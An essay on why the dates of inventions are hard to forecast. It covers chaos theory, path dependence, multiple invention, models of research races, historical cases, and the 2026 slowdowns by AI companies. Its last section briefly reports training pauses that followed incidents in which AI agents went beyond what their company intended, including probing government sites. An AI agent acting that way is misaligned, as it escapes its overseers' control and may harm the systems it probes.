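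A forecaster never knows the starting state exactly, so *δ*₀ is the error in her measurements. If she can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecast is useful until *δ*(*t*) reaches Δ, which happens after

*T* = ln(Δ/*δ*₀)/*λ*.

This is her prediction horizon. Because it depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, instruments that are ten times more accurate always extend it by 2.3/*λ*, however accurate the old ones were.

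Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, uses pinball as an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius *R* = 2 cm, separated by gaps of *L* = 5 cm. Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, where its edge faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, so they bounce off in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* = 5 times as far apart as before. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

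Suppose a player knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. After another bounce or two, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table. Measuring its position a thousand times more precisely would let the player predict only about four more bounces (ln 1000 ÷ ln 5).

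Heninger says that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. This claim seems too strong for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would put the prediction horizon at about 22 bounces. But this hardly weakens his argument, because ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

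*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that some things cannot be predicted reliably, however intelligent the forecaster is. If the dates of distant inventions are among them, neither better human forecasters nor a future AI that forecasts far better than people could predict those dates reliably.

Knowing that a system is chaotic does not tell anyone how far ahead it can be predicted, though. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose work made chaos famous, wrote of his own subject that the theory guaranteeing the eventual decay of predictability "says nothing about the rate of decay" (Lorenz 1975). AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives two extreme cases. The rock in the Earth's mantle may move chaotically, but its Lyapunov time (1/*λ*) is probably at least 100,000 years, so this chaos does not limit any forecast that people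 care about. For chaos in the neurons of a brain, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. Nobody has measured the Lyapunov time for the history of technology.

The figure for brains may matter for AGI in particular. Some researchers estimate how hard AGI will be to build by asking how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain, since a complete simulation should be able to do whatever a brain does. If single neurons behave chaotically, a simulation may have to model proteins or even atoms, which would take vastly more computing power. Heninger and Johnson therefore think people should put more weight on AGI being extremely hard to build. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that chaos cannot do anything useful for a brain that a random number generator could not do for a computer. That seems a good reply, and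 AI has also advanced a long way since 2023 without simulating a human brain.

### Weather and climate

Computer simulations of the weather are fairly accurate for a few days. After about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year. Such a guess is still useful. Nobody can say a year ahead whether it will snow in Chicago on 14 January, but anyone can safely predict that January will be colder than July. The difference between the seasons depends on how much sunlight reaches the city, which small changes in today's wind do not affect.

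The average cost of a technology may be easier to predict than the date of a single invention, much as the climate is easier to predict than the weather on one day. The price of solar panels reflects the work of thousands of engineers, so one engineer's bad year hardly affects it. This may be partly why Farmer and Lafond could estimate how wrong their cost forecasts would be without knowing which inventions would bring costs down.

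Averages are not always predictable either. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and that others can settle into any of several patterns depending on how they start. A forecaster in 1700 who used the average rate of economic growth over the previous thousand years to predict the next two hundred would have been badly wrong.

### Can better data always help?

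According to the formula for *T*, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if her measurements are good enough, although the precision required soon becomes absurd. Lorenz suggested in 1969 that the weather may be even less predictable, with a forecast horizon that no improvement in the data could extend.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the idea. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the storm double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast storms seven days ahead. If its designers halve the width of the boxes, the model can represent smaller features of the air. But if errors in those features grow twice as fast, the finer model gains only half of seven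 days. Halving the boxes again gains a quarter of seven days. Even if the designers could go on for ever, the horizon would only approach

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

A forecaster could see further than that only if she had no error at all.

When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave like this. The main objection to Lorenz's own model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution that fits them poorly. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two-dimensional flow the interaction of many small parts can make the large-scale motion more predictable. After studying simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern may often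 spoil regional forecasts before errors in the smallest features have time to spread.

A newer challenge comes from work with GraphCast, an AI weather model. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given the model's best forecasts for dates throughout 2020. These conditions reduced its error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained after 33 days. But Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to choose the conditions, so no forecaster could have done the same at the time. The same conditions improved a second AI model's forecasts by at most 21%, which suggests that part of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's faults.

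An AI model may also not be the right instrument for this test. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig gave weather models starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual error. The small differences grew rapidly in the physics-based models, as Lorenz expected, but not in the AI model. GraphCast might therefore seem predictable for a month partly because it lacks the process that limits real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the version they used cannot represent smaller weather features. So the two-week limit is open to dispute, but their result does not refute it.

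If inventions had a limit of this kind, finer detail about laboratories would soon stop helping. Knowing every research programme might let a forecaster see several years ahead, and knowing every experiment might add another year. Knowing every conversation between researchers might add only a few months, because people change their minds much faster than institutions change their programmes. No evidence shows that invention works this way, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that enough inside information would eventually make the date predictable.

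### Accidents that last

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a brief look at whether human societies are chaotic, finds fairly clear evidence that traffic flow can be chaotic and weaker evidence of chaos in financial markets. For history as a whole, it rephrases the question as whether a single person can have a lasting impact, and leaves that to historians.

Someone forecasting dates can ask a narrower question. If an inventor falls ill for a month, does the delay grow, as an error does in pinball, or does it shrink because somebody else makes the invention at about the same time?

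The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how small accidents can have permanent effects. Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them, because users can share parts, skills and repair shops. A lucky early lead can then become impossible to overturn. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the route taken to reach it.

Arthur and his colleagues studied it with an urn model. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back, along with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. The first few draws have a very large effect on where it settles. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, the final share has an 80% chance of lying between about 64% and 76%.

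Unlike a chaotic system, the urn becomes more predictable as time passes. When a technology is young, a forecaster may have no idea which design will win, but a few years later she may be almost sure.

Path dependence mostly affects the form a technology takes, but it can also affect dates when a milestone depends on a design that lost. Around a third of the vehicles on American roads in 1900 were electric. Petrol cars then took over, and electric cars did not sell in large numbers again until the 2010s. If a few early decisions had gone the other way, companies might have spent the twentieth century improving batteries instead of engines, and the modern electric car might have arrived decades sooner. It is hard to know how much sooner, because batteries in 1900 were heavy and weak, and a century of investment might not have improved them as much as it improved engines.

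Some inventions also seem to have depended on one person. Chester Carlson made the first dry photocopy in 1938. More than twenty companies turned his invention down over the next few years, and the first successful office copier based on it did not go on sale until 1959. No rival is known to have been close to the same method. Without Carlson, offices might have waited much longer for a good copier.

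The science writer Matt Ridley cites the wheeled suitcase as an invention nobody thought of until very late. Wheels and suitcases had existed for a long time when Bernard Sadow applied for his patent in 1970. A forecaster who predicts an invention once its last missing part is available, as the cases of virtual reality and the computer suggest, would have expected the wheeled suitcase generations earlier.

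### Inventions made more than once

Carlson's case may be unusual. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray's lawyer reached the patent office. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* lists other pairs. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

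Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. But they thought nobody can know in advance what the inventions will be, and they did not claim to have a method of forecasting.

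In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle and that it is the ones made only once that need a special explanation. He thought that often a second scientist had been working towards the same discovery but gave up after reading that someone else had made it. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, he had found 261 examples of multiple discovery, and noted that the idea was itself a multiple discovery. Merton (1963) adds that Marxists and anti-Marxists, lawyers and engineers had all drawn attention to the pattern over the previous century and a half.

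This claim risks being impossible to disprove. A discovery with two discoverers supports it, and Merton can explain a discovery with only one by saying that the others stopped looking. A better test is to find discoveries that someone made but failed to pass on, and check whether other people made them too. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton, gives his example of the chemist Henry Cavendish, who kept many of his results to himself. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

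Cavendish did not publish his work, so for other scientists it was as if he had never done it. The time until someone else made the same discovery therefore shows roughly how long losing one person delays a discovery. The table lists his case with several others.

| Discovery or invention | First | Next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, patent filing | Bell, 1876 | Gray, 1876 | Hours |
| Flight of an aircraft with their jet engine | von Ohain, 1939 | Whittle, 1941 | Under 2 years |
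| Law of electric force | Cavendish, about 1773 | Coulomb, 1785 | About 12 years |
| Natural selection | Darwin, 1838 | Wallace, 1858 | About 20 years |
| Laws of inheritance | Mendel, 1866 | de Vries and Correns, 1900 | 34 years |
| Law of electric current | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years |

These are famous cases rather than a fair sample, and most are scientific discoveries, which may have fewer people competing to make them than profitable machines do. Still, someone else made the same discovery or invention in every case, which supports Merton. The gaps range from hours to nearly half a century, so an invention can be close to inevitable while its date still depends heavily on who is working on it.

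Chance alone could also produce many of Merton's multiples. Kevin Kelly (2010), who argues that the evolution of technology converges on the same inventions, reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton studied Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found inventors to be almost interchangeable. But even if inventors are interchangeable, they might all fail. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery before news of it spreads, and that on average one of them does. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, so about 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer in that period, 37% have one, 18% have two and 6% have three.

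This fits Merton's figures quite well. His list contains 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three, a ratio of 3.5 to 1, and the Poisson distribution gives 3 to 1. On these assumptions, about 42% of the discoveries that people make are multiples, meaning they have more than one discoverer, and more than a third of the discoveries within reach are left for later. Merton's list cannot confirm that last figure, because it contains only multiples and nobody can list what people failed to discover.

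In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. He found that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or an experimental error. If so, the timing of accidental inventions should be the hardest to predict, which fits the case of X-rays. Timing should be easier to predict when many people are deliberately working toward an invention.

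### When are two inventions the same?

How often simultaneous invention happens depends on how loosely one describes an invention. Edison and Swan both made lamps with a glowing carbon thread in a glass bulb. But Edison's thread, unlike those in Swan's early lamps, had a high electrical resistance, which let him light a whole district from one power station without thick, ruinously expensive copper wires. Kilby connected the parts of his first integrated circuit with tiny wires attached by hand, while Noyce's design printed the connections onto the chip, which made mass production possible. A historian could reasonably call each pair one invention made twice or two different inventions.

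"At about the same time" is just as vague. The steamboat is a standard example of a multiple invention. The Marquis de Jouffroy ran one on the Saône in France in 1783, and Robert Fulton began the first lasting commercial service on the Hudson in 1807. Fulton knew about some of the earlier boats, so he was not working independently. A gap of 24 years is short for a historian asking whether somebody would have built a steamboat, but it would have been very long for a canal company deciding in 1783 whether to dig.

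The right description depends on which milestone the forecaster is dating. If the milestone is any electric lamp that works indoors, Swan's lamp counts, and losing Edison would have made little difference. If it is electric light in ordinary homes, the effect of losing Edison depends on how soon someone else would have built the whole system of lamps, cables and generators. Lists of multiples mostly concern first demonstrations, so they are weaker evidence that the dates of later milestones are robust.

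### Losing one team of ten

The more teams there are working on an invention, the less its date depends on any one of them. Suppose ten teams work independently on the same invention, each with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. Each team alone would take 20 years on average. Together, their hazard rates add up to 50% a year, so the average wait for the first success is 2 years. If one team closes, the total falls to 45% a year and the average wait rises to 2.2 years, a delay of less than three months.

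Losing one of *n* teams adds 20/(*n*(*n* − 1)) years to the average wait, so the effect of losing one shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

| Teams | Average wait for the first success | 80% interval | Delay from losing one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 2 to 46 years | No invention |
| 2 | 10 years | 1 to 23 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 5 months to 9 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 2 years | 3 months to 5 years | Under 3 months |

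Pure accident, one of MacIntyre's sources of unpredictability, can have little effect on the date of an invention when many teams are pursuing it. If a workshop fire stops one team of ten for the first year, the average date of the first success moves by only about a month. The other nine teams make the disturbance about twelve times smaller, whereas each bounce in pinball makes a small disturbance five times larger. In a crowded field, the date is therefore the opposite of chaotic, though the fire may well change who wins, which patent everyone has to license and which design the industry adopts.

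The calculation assumes that the teams have nothing in common, but real teams may all be waiting for the same material, have read the same mistaken paper or depend on the same government for money. Suppose none of the ten can begin until a certain component exists, and the forecaster thinks it will take anywhere from 5 to 35 years to arrive. Almost all her uncertainty is then about the component, not the two years the teams need afterwards. If ten teams succeed in the same year, that is good evidence that a shared obstacle had held them all back, but not that anyone could have predicted when it would disappear.

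An accident can also affect every team at once if it changes something they all depend on. Wars have moved the dates of many technologies, and a war can begin because of something small. Several groups of researchers were interested in jet engines and nuclear reactors by 1939, so losing one engineer might not have changed the dates of those inventions much. The dates probably would have changed much more without the war or the government money that came with it. Teams also speed up or give up when they learn what the others are doing, and the calculation leaves that out.

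### Steering what nobody can predict

Good pinball players can keep a ball in play for a very long time, which seems odd if nobody can predict its path for more than 12 bounces. Heninger answers that they avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is easy to predict. His critics think he concedes the main point here, since this shows that a player can control a game without predicting it. In the discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader said that chaotic systems could just as well be called steerable systems. Small pushes have large effects, so someone who knows a system's state can direct it with very little force.

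A pinball player who can see the ball's path only to within a tenth of a millimetre could still keep the ball between the disks indefinitely if she could nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre before each nudge, but never get larger. Without nudges, even atomic precision would keep the ball there for only 12 bounces. If she could nudge the ball only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach 6 cm between nudges and she would lose the ball.

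In reply to critics, AI Impacts accepts that people can control some chaotic systems, but only if their corrections arrive faster than the Lyapunov time, before the error has grown too large to undo. Controlling the weather, for example, would require daily adjustments. Other readers in the same discussion added that control ends as soon as the person steering loses contact with the system, and that steering requires knowing the system's state.

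The Apollo programme is a good example of steering towards a date. In 1961 Kennedy set a deadline of landing on the moon by the end of the decade. Nobody could have predicted then that a fire on the launch pad would kill three astronauts in January 1967, after which NASA did not fly a crew until October 1968. But the managers could see how far behind they were and change the plan. When the lunar lander was late in 1968, they sent the next crew around the moon without one, and the landing still met the deadline. A forecaster in 1961 would have done better to ask how determined the government was, and how much it could afford to spend on recovering from accidents, than to try to foresee the accidents.

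Steering towards a date works only if the people in charge can tell which corrections will help. Governments have spent decades steering towards fusion power and have missed many dates, because for much of that time nobody knew what to change. Steering also works best when one group is in control. When several companies or governments steer towards different dates, each one's corrections lead the others to make new ones. The weather and a pinball don't have this complication, because they don't react to what people expect of them.

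## What changes when the date depends on rivals' choices?

Two companies that want the same patent watch each other. If one hires fifty engineers, its rival may hire a hundred, give up, or change nothing because it expected the hiring. Someone forecasting the date of the invention has to predict these reactions as well as the engineering progress.

To describe a strategic system like this one fully, a forecaster has to say who the agents are, what each can do, what each knows and what each wants. She can then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

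| | Chaotic system | Strategic system |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A pinball between three disks | Two companies racing for a patent |
| Main source of error | Small errors of measurement that grow | Ignorance of what the agents want, know and expect of one another |
| What better data buys | A slightly longer prediction horizon | A great deal if it reveals a firm plan, little if the agents are undecided or choose at random |
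| Does publishing a forecast matter? | No | Often, because the agents can read it |
| Tools that help | Simulations from many slightly different starting points, long-run averages | Game theory, budgets, contracts, knowledge of who would lose by changing course |

In the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns by extending an aeroplane's recent path. *The Predictioneer's Predicament*, an essay by aelkus, uses this case to show how well prediction can work. Better radar would have improved the aim as long as pilots flew as before, but it would have helped much less against a pilot who knew how the guns were aimed and turned whenever a shell was due.

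The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised a similar distinction in his book *Sapiens*. In Miessler's summary, *First and Second Order Chaos* (2017), first-order chaos, such as the weather, does not respond to predictions, while second-order chaos, such as stock markets and politics, does. Miessler calls second-order chaos "infinitely less predictable".

A system can react to predictions without being chaotic. Drivers choose their side of the road according to what they expect other drivers to do, yet the forecast that the French will drive on the right tomorrow is more reliable than any weather forecast, and publishing it would not make it less so. Rivals also react to one another when nobody has published a forecast, so a race differs from the weather even if the forecast is kept secret.

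### Buying a chance of winning

If every team's hazard rate is fixed, the average wait for the first success is easy to calculate. But real firms choose how hard to try, and the economist Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, built that choice into a model. Each firm pays a sum *x* at the start and receives a hazard rate *h*(*x*) in return. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth *V*, and the others get nothing. If a firm's rivals have a combined hazard rate of *a*, and it discounts future money at an interest rate *r*, its expected profit is

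*Vh*(*x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*.

A firm with more rivals is less likely to win, so in Loury's equilibrium it spends less. The date still comes earlier when more firms compete, because the existing firms together cut their spending by less than the new firm adds.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in an article that reformulated Loury's, changed how firms pay. Their firms spend *x* every year until somebody succeeds, so that, apart from any fixed cost, expected profit is

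(*Vh*(*x*) − *x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*).

A race with more firms ends sooner, so a firm that spends heavily expects to do so for less time. Each firm therefore spends more as rivals join, which is the opposite of Loury's result.

Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth $6 billion, the interest rate is 5%, and doubling a hazard rate quadruples its cost. A hazard rate of 5% a year costs $750 million if firms pay at the start, or $100 million a year if they pay as they go. At these costs, a firm without rivals chooses 5% under either arrangement. The table gives the average wait for the first success.

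| Firms | Every hazard rate fixed at 5% | Firms pay at the start | Firms pay every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 10.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 5.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |

With ten firms, the average wait is two and a half times as long when they pay for their research up front as when they pay every year. A forecaster who knew the prize, the technology and the number of competitors could still be wrong by that factor if she misunderstood how they fund their research.

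Loury also found that each firm spends more than is best for the firms as a group, because it ignores the harm its success does to the others. In the example, two competing firms that pay every year spend $139 million each. If they could commit to maximising their combined profit, they would spend about $68 million each, and the average wait would rise from 8.5 years to 12. Rivals may therefore sincerely want a slower race but still refuse to slow down alone.

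Past research matters in most real races, but Doraszelski (2003) points out that it has no bearing on a firm's current effort in either model. A firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, so no firm tries to catch up with a leader or is tempted to drop out because it has fallen behind. Reinganum (1989), in *The Timing Of Innovation*, surveys these models along with her own, which lets firms vary their spending during the race, but Doraszelski classes that one as memoryless too. The models' predictions about the direction of the effects are more believable than the exact dates they give.

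### When waiting pays

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when a starship should leave for Barnard's Star if engines keep improving. Waiting can bring an earlier arrival, because a faster ship will overtake one that leaves too early. But a ship that waits too long will arrive behind those that left before it.

The blog Centauri Dreams gives his starting figures. The star is six light years away, and at 150 kilometres a second the trip would take 12,000 years. Suppose that attainable speed doubles every century. A crew that waits *t* years arrives after

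*t* + 12,000 × 2^(−*t*/100) years.

At first, each year of waiting saves many years of travel. The crew should leave when the saving falls to one year, which happens when the trip takes 100 ÷ ln 2, or about 144 years. They would leave about 640 years from now and arrive in about 780. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes a similar answer from Kennedy, with 635 years of waiting and 145 of travel.

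The best date to leave depends heavily on the growth rate. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes a later calculation by the astrophysicist René Heller, who drew a curve of speeds from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft in 2015. The curve rises by about 4.7% a year. At that rate, the crew on Kennedy's trip would do best to leave in about 140 years, and would arrive about 20 years later. Readers of the blog objected that the curve mixes trains with unpiloted probes, and that spacecraft leaving the Earth have hardly become faster since the 1960s.

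If the growth rate is right, though, a large error in the departure date causes a smaller delay in arrival. At Kennedy's rate, leaving a century too early delays arrival by about 44 years, and leaving a century too late delays it by about 28. The date of a first launch could therefore be much harder to predict than the date of a first arrival.

Kennedy treats growth as something that happens while the crew waits. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that waiting for next year's faster computer always seems sensible, but if everyone waited, the sales that pay for faster computers would collapse. So the crew can count on better engines only if other people build worse ones first. Kennedy thought calculating when to leave would matter most in a race between groups to settle a planet, since a group that left at the wrong time could arrive last.

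A firm may also wait because it does not know what the prize will be worth. The economist Helen Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied research projects that a firm cannot undo once it has paid for them. Suppose a single firm can pay $1 billion for a hazard rate of 10% a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the value of the prize has no trend but a volatility of 20% a year. The project breaks even when the prize is worth $1.5 billion. But the value may fall after the firm has paid, so the firm should wait until the prize is worth the break-even value multiplied by

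*β*/(*β* − 1), where *β* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*σ*²).

Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is the volatility. The multiplier is about 1.86, so the firm waits until the prize is worth $2.8 billion. If the prize is worth $1.5 billion today, there is a 46% chance that it never reaches that level and the firm never starts, even though the project would already pay for itself on average.

When two firms compete, each would like to wait but fears that the other will start first and win. Weeds found that in some cases one firm starts early and the other follows later. In others, both wait even longer than a single firm would, because starting would provoke the other into a patent race. She compares firms in this second group to long-distance runners who stay together at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end. An outsider who saw no investment might conclude that nobody believed in the technology,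 even though both firms were ready to start within weeks of each other.

### One equilibrium, several equilibria, or dice

Strategic systems can be more predictable than chaotic ones because agents sometimes correct one another's mistakes. In the race between two firms that pay every year, each chooses a hazard rate of 5.9%. Suppose one wrongly believes its rival has chosen 9%. Its best response is to choose 6.1%, and the rival's best response to that is 5.9%. The initial error of 3.1 percentage points becomes about ten times smaller with each response, whereas each bounce in pinball makes an error at least five times larger.

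So a forecaster who understands the incentives could estimate this average wait of 8.5 years without knowing about every rumour or change of mind. She still could not predict the year, because the research depends on luck, and the 80% interval for the wait runs from 11 months to almost 20 years. The equilibrium lets her predict the firms' effort, which reduces her uncertainty only if she was unsure about that effort.

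When there are several equilibria, knowing everyone's incentives is not enough to predict the date. Weeds found cases with a range of equilibria. In each one, both firms start when the prize reaches the same value, but that value differs between equilibria. The firms would do best to settle on one particular value, but nothing guarantees that they will. Or suppose two governments would each fund a technology only if the other did. If both expect a race, the technology might arrive in 8 years, and if both expect restraint, in 30. A forecaster who thinks these equally likely should not say "about 19 years", because neither outcome would produce that date. She needs to find out what the governments expect of each other, and a single speech could change those expectations.

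The agents may also have a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose two companies would each gain $300 million once a regulator approved a new kind of vehicle, but whichever applied first would have to spend $100 million on tests that served both, so each would rather the other applied first. In one possible equilibrium, one company applies at once while the other waits. But if neither can count on the other to apply, both can choose when to apply at random. At an interest rate of 5%, each then applies with a hazard rate of 10% a year, which is just high enough to make the other indifferent between applying and waiting.

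The first application comes after 5 years on average, with an 80% interval from 6 months to nearly 12 years. Even someone who had read every document in both companies could not make a better forecast, because neither company has settled on a date. In pinball, by contrast, more precise measurement always extends the forecast a little.

### Apollo and the human genome

In April 1961, a month before President Kennedy announced his deadline for a moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised the White House on how to beat the Soviet Union in space. He thought the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the moon first, and could do it in 1967 or 1968 with an all-out effort. The landing came in July 1969, only a year or two later than he forecast.

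The public deadline helped make this possible. The government kept paying because missing the deadline or losing the race would have embarrassed it, and in 1966 NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. The actual Soviet effort had much less influence on the date. Soviet leaders did not approve a programme to land people on the moon until 1964, and all four launches of their moon rocket failed. The American effort depended on what Americans feared the Soviet Union might do, so a forecaster in 1961 could have ignored the state of Soviet engineering and still been roughly right about the date.

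In September 1963 Kennedy suggested to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together. If Soviet leaders had accepted, the deadline could well have slipped, because neither side would have feared losing.

Later deadlines did worse. In 2004 President George W. Bush announced that Americans would return to the moon by 2020. But no rival was close to landing people there, funding fell short of the plan, and his successor cancelled the programme in 2010. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest asking what a government would lose by missing a date before treating that date as a forecast.

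The race to sequence the human genome shows more directly how a new rival can change a date. The public Human Genome Project had planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company, later named Celera, would sequence the genome within three years. By September the public project had moved its target to 2003 and added a new goal, a working draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

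As Lee and Wilde's model predicts, the existing team tried harder after a competitor arrived. But we can't credit rivalry with the full two years. Faster sequencing machines arrived at about the same time, and the public project bought many of them, so it might have finished early even without Celera.

Competition also changed the milestone. Before 1998 the public project had been working towards a complete and highly accurate sequence, but a race rewards being first to announce a result. The drafts of 2000 had many gaps, and the sequence declared complete in 2003 still lacked about 8% of the genome, which scientists did not finish sequencing until 2022. A 1997 forecast of a complete sequence in 2005 would have been two years too late by the 2003 standard and 17 years too early by the 2022 standard.

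### The AI race in 2026

In 2026, some of the companies trying to build more capable AI chose to go more slowly than they could. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its frontier training over the summer and moved resources to safety. One part of that pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it stopped training its latest models, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts as its second pause in three months. Both pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what the company intended. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

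In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI progress to slow enough for safety work to keep up. In a second part, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft, and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

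Amodei also wants Congress to make every leading company slow down. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law:

- companies would assess the risks of a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it;
- government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block a release;
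- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee;
- a limit would apply to AI that builds its own successors;
- companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

To limit AI that improves itself, he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model in research on later ones. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, with exceptions for safety work.

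OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies could raise those limits as safety methods improve. UA.News notes that they did not explain governments' role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. President Trump had responded sceptically to the September calls for a slowdown, so it was unclear whether the US government, the only one that could bind all the American companies, was willing to do so.

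### Did the pauses move dates by weeks or by years?

The delays that companies announced add up to weeks, or a few months at most. Some may have slowed progress by less than they seem to. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its six weeks, which Amodei says will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because it disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

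A pause at one company may also have little effect on when anyone first reaches a milestone. If only the leader pauses, the first arrival is delayed by the length of the pause or of the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. If a company in second place pauses, the date may not move at all. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, one American company pausing alone could delay the first arrival by a few months at most, and all of them together by about a year. A longer delay would require China to pause too.

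These limits assume that the trailing companies keep moving at the same speed. They might instead slow down, because they would have less to learn from the leader's models or because the pressure has eased. They might also speed up if they see a chance to win. In Lee and Wilde's research-race model, a firm responds to a slower rival by spending less, while in Loury's it spends more. In the two-firm examples above, the response is much smaller than the rival's change.

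The evidence from the companies is mixed. OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay with a proposal the same day. Google apparently did not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site hostile to the proposal, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but this claim needs better confirmation. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed in early December to make its GPT-6 models available in a coding tool that SpaceX, another competitor, had bought. Companies can pause some training and still compete hard for customers.

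Anthropic presents its approach as a "race to the top", in which it adopts good practices and competitive pressure leads other companies to copy them. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Both effects could be real. Competition for staff might lead rivals to copy a safety practice, while the release of a powerful model leads them to bring forward their next one. If so, a forecaster can't tell from Anthropic's pauses alone whether the company brings the date forward or delays it overall.

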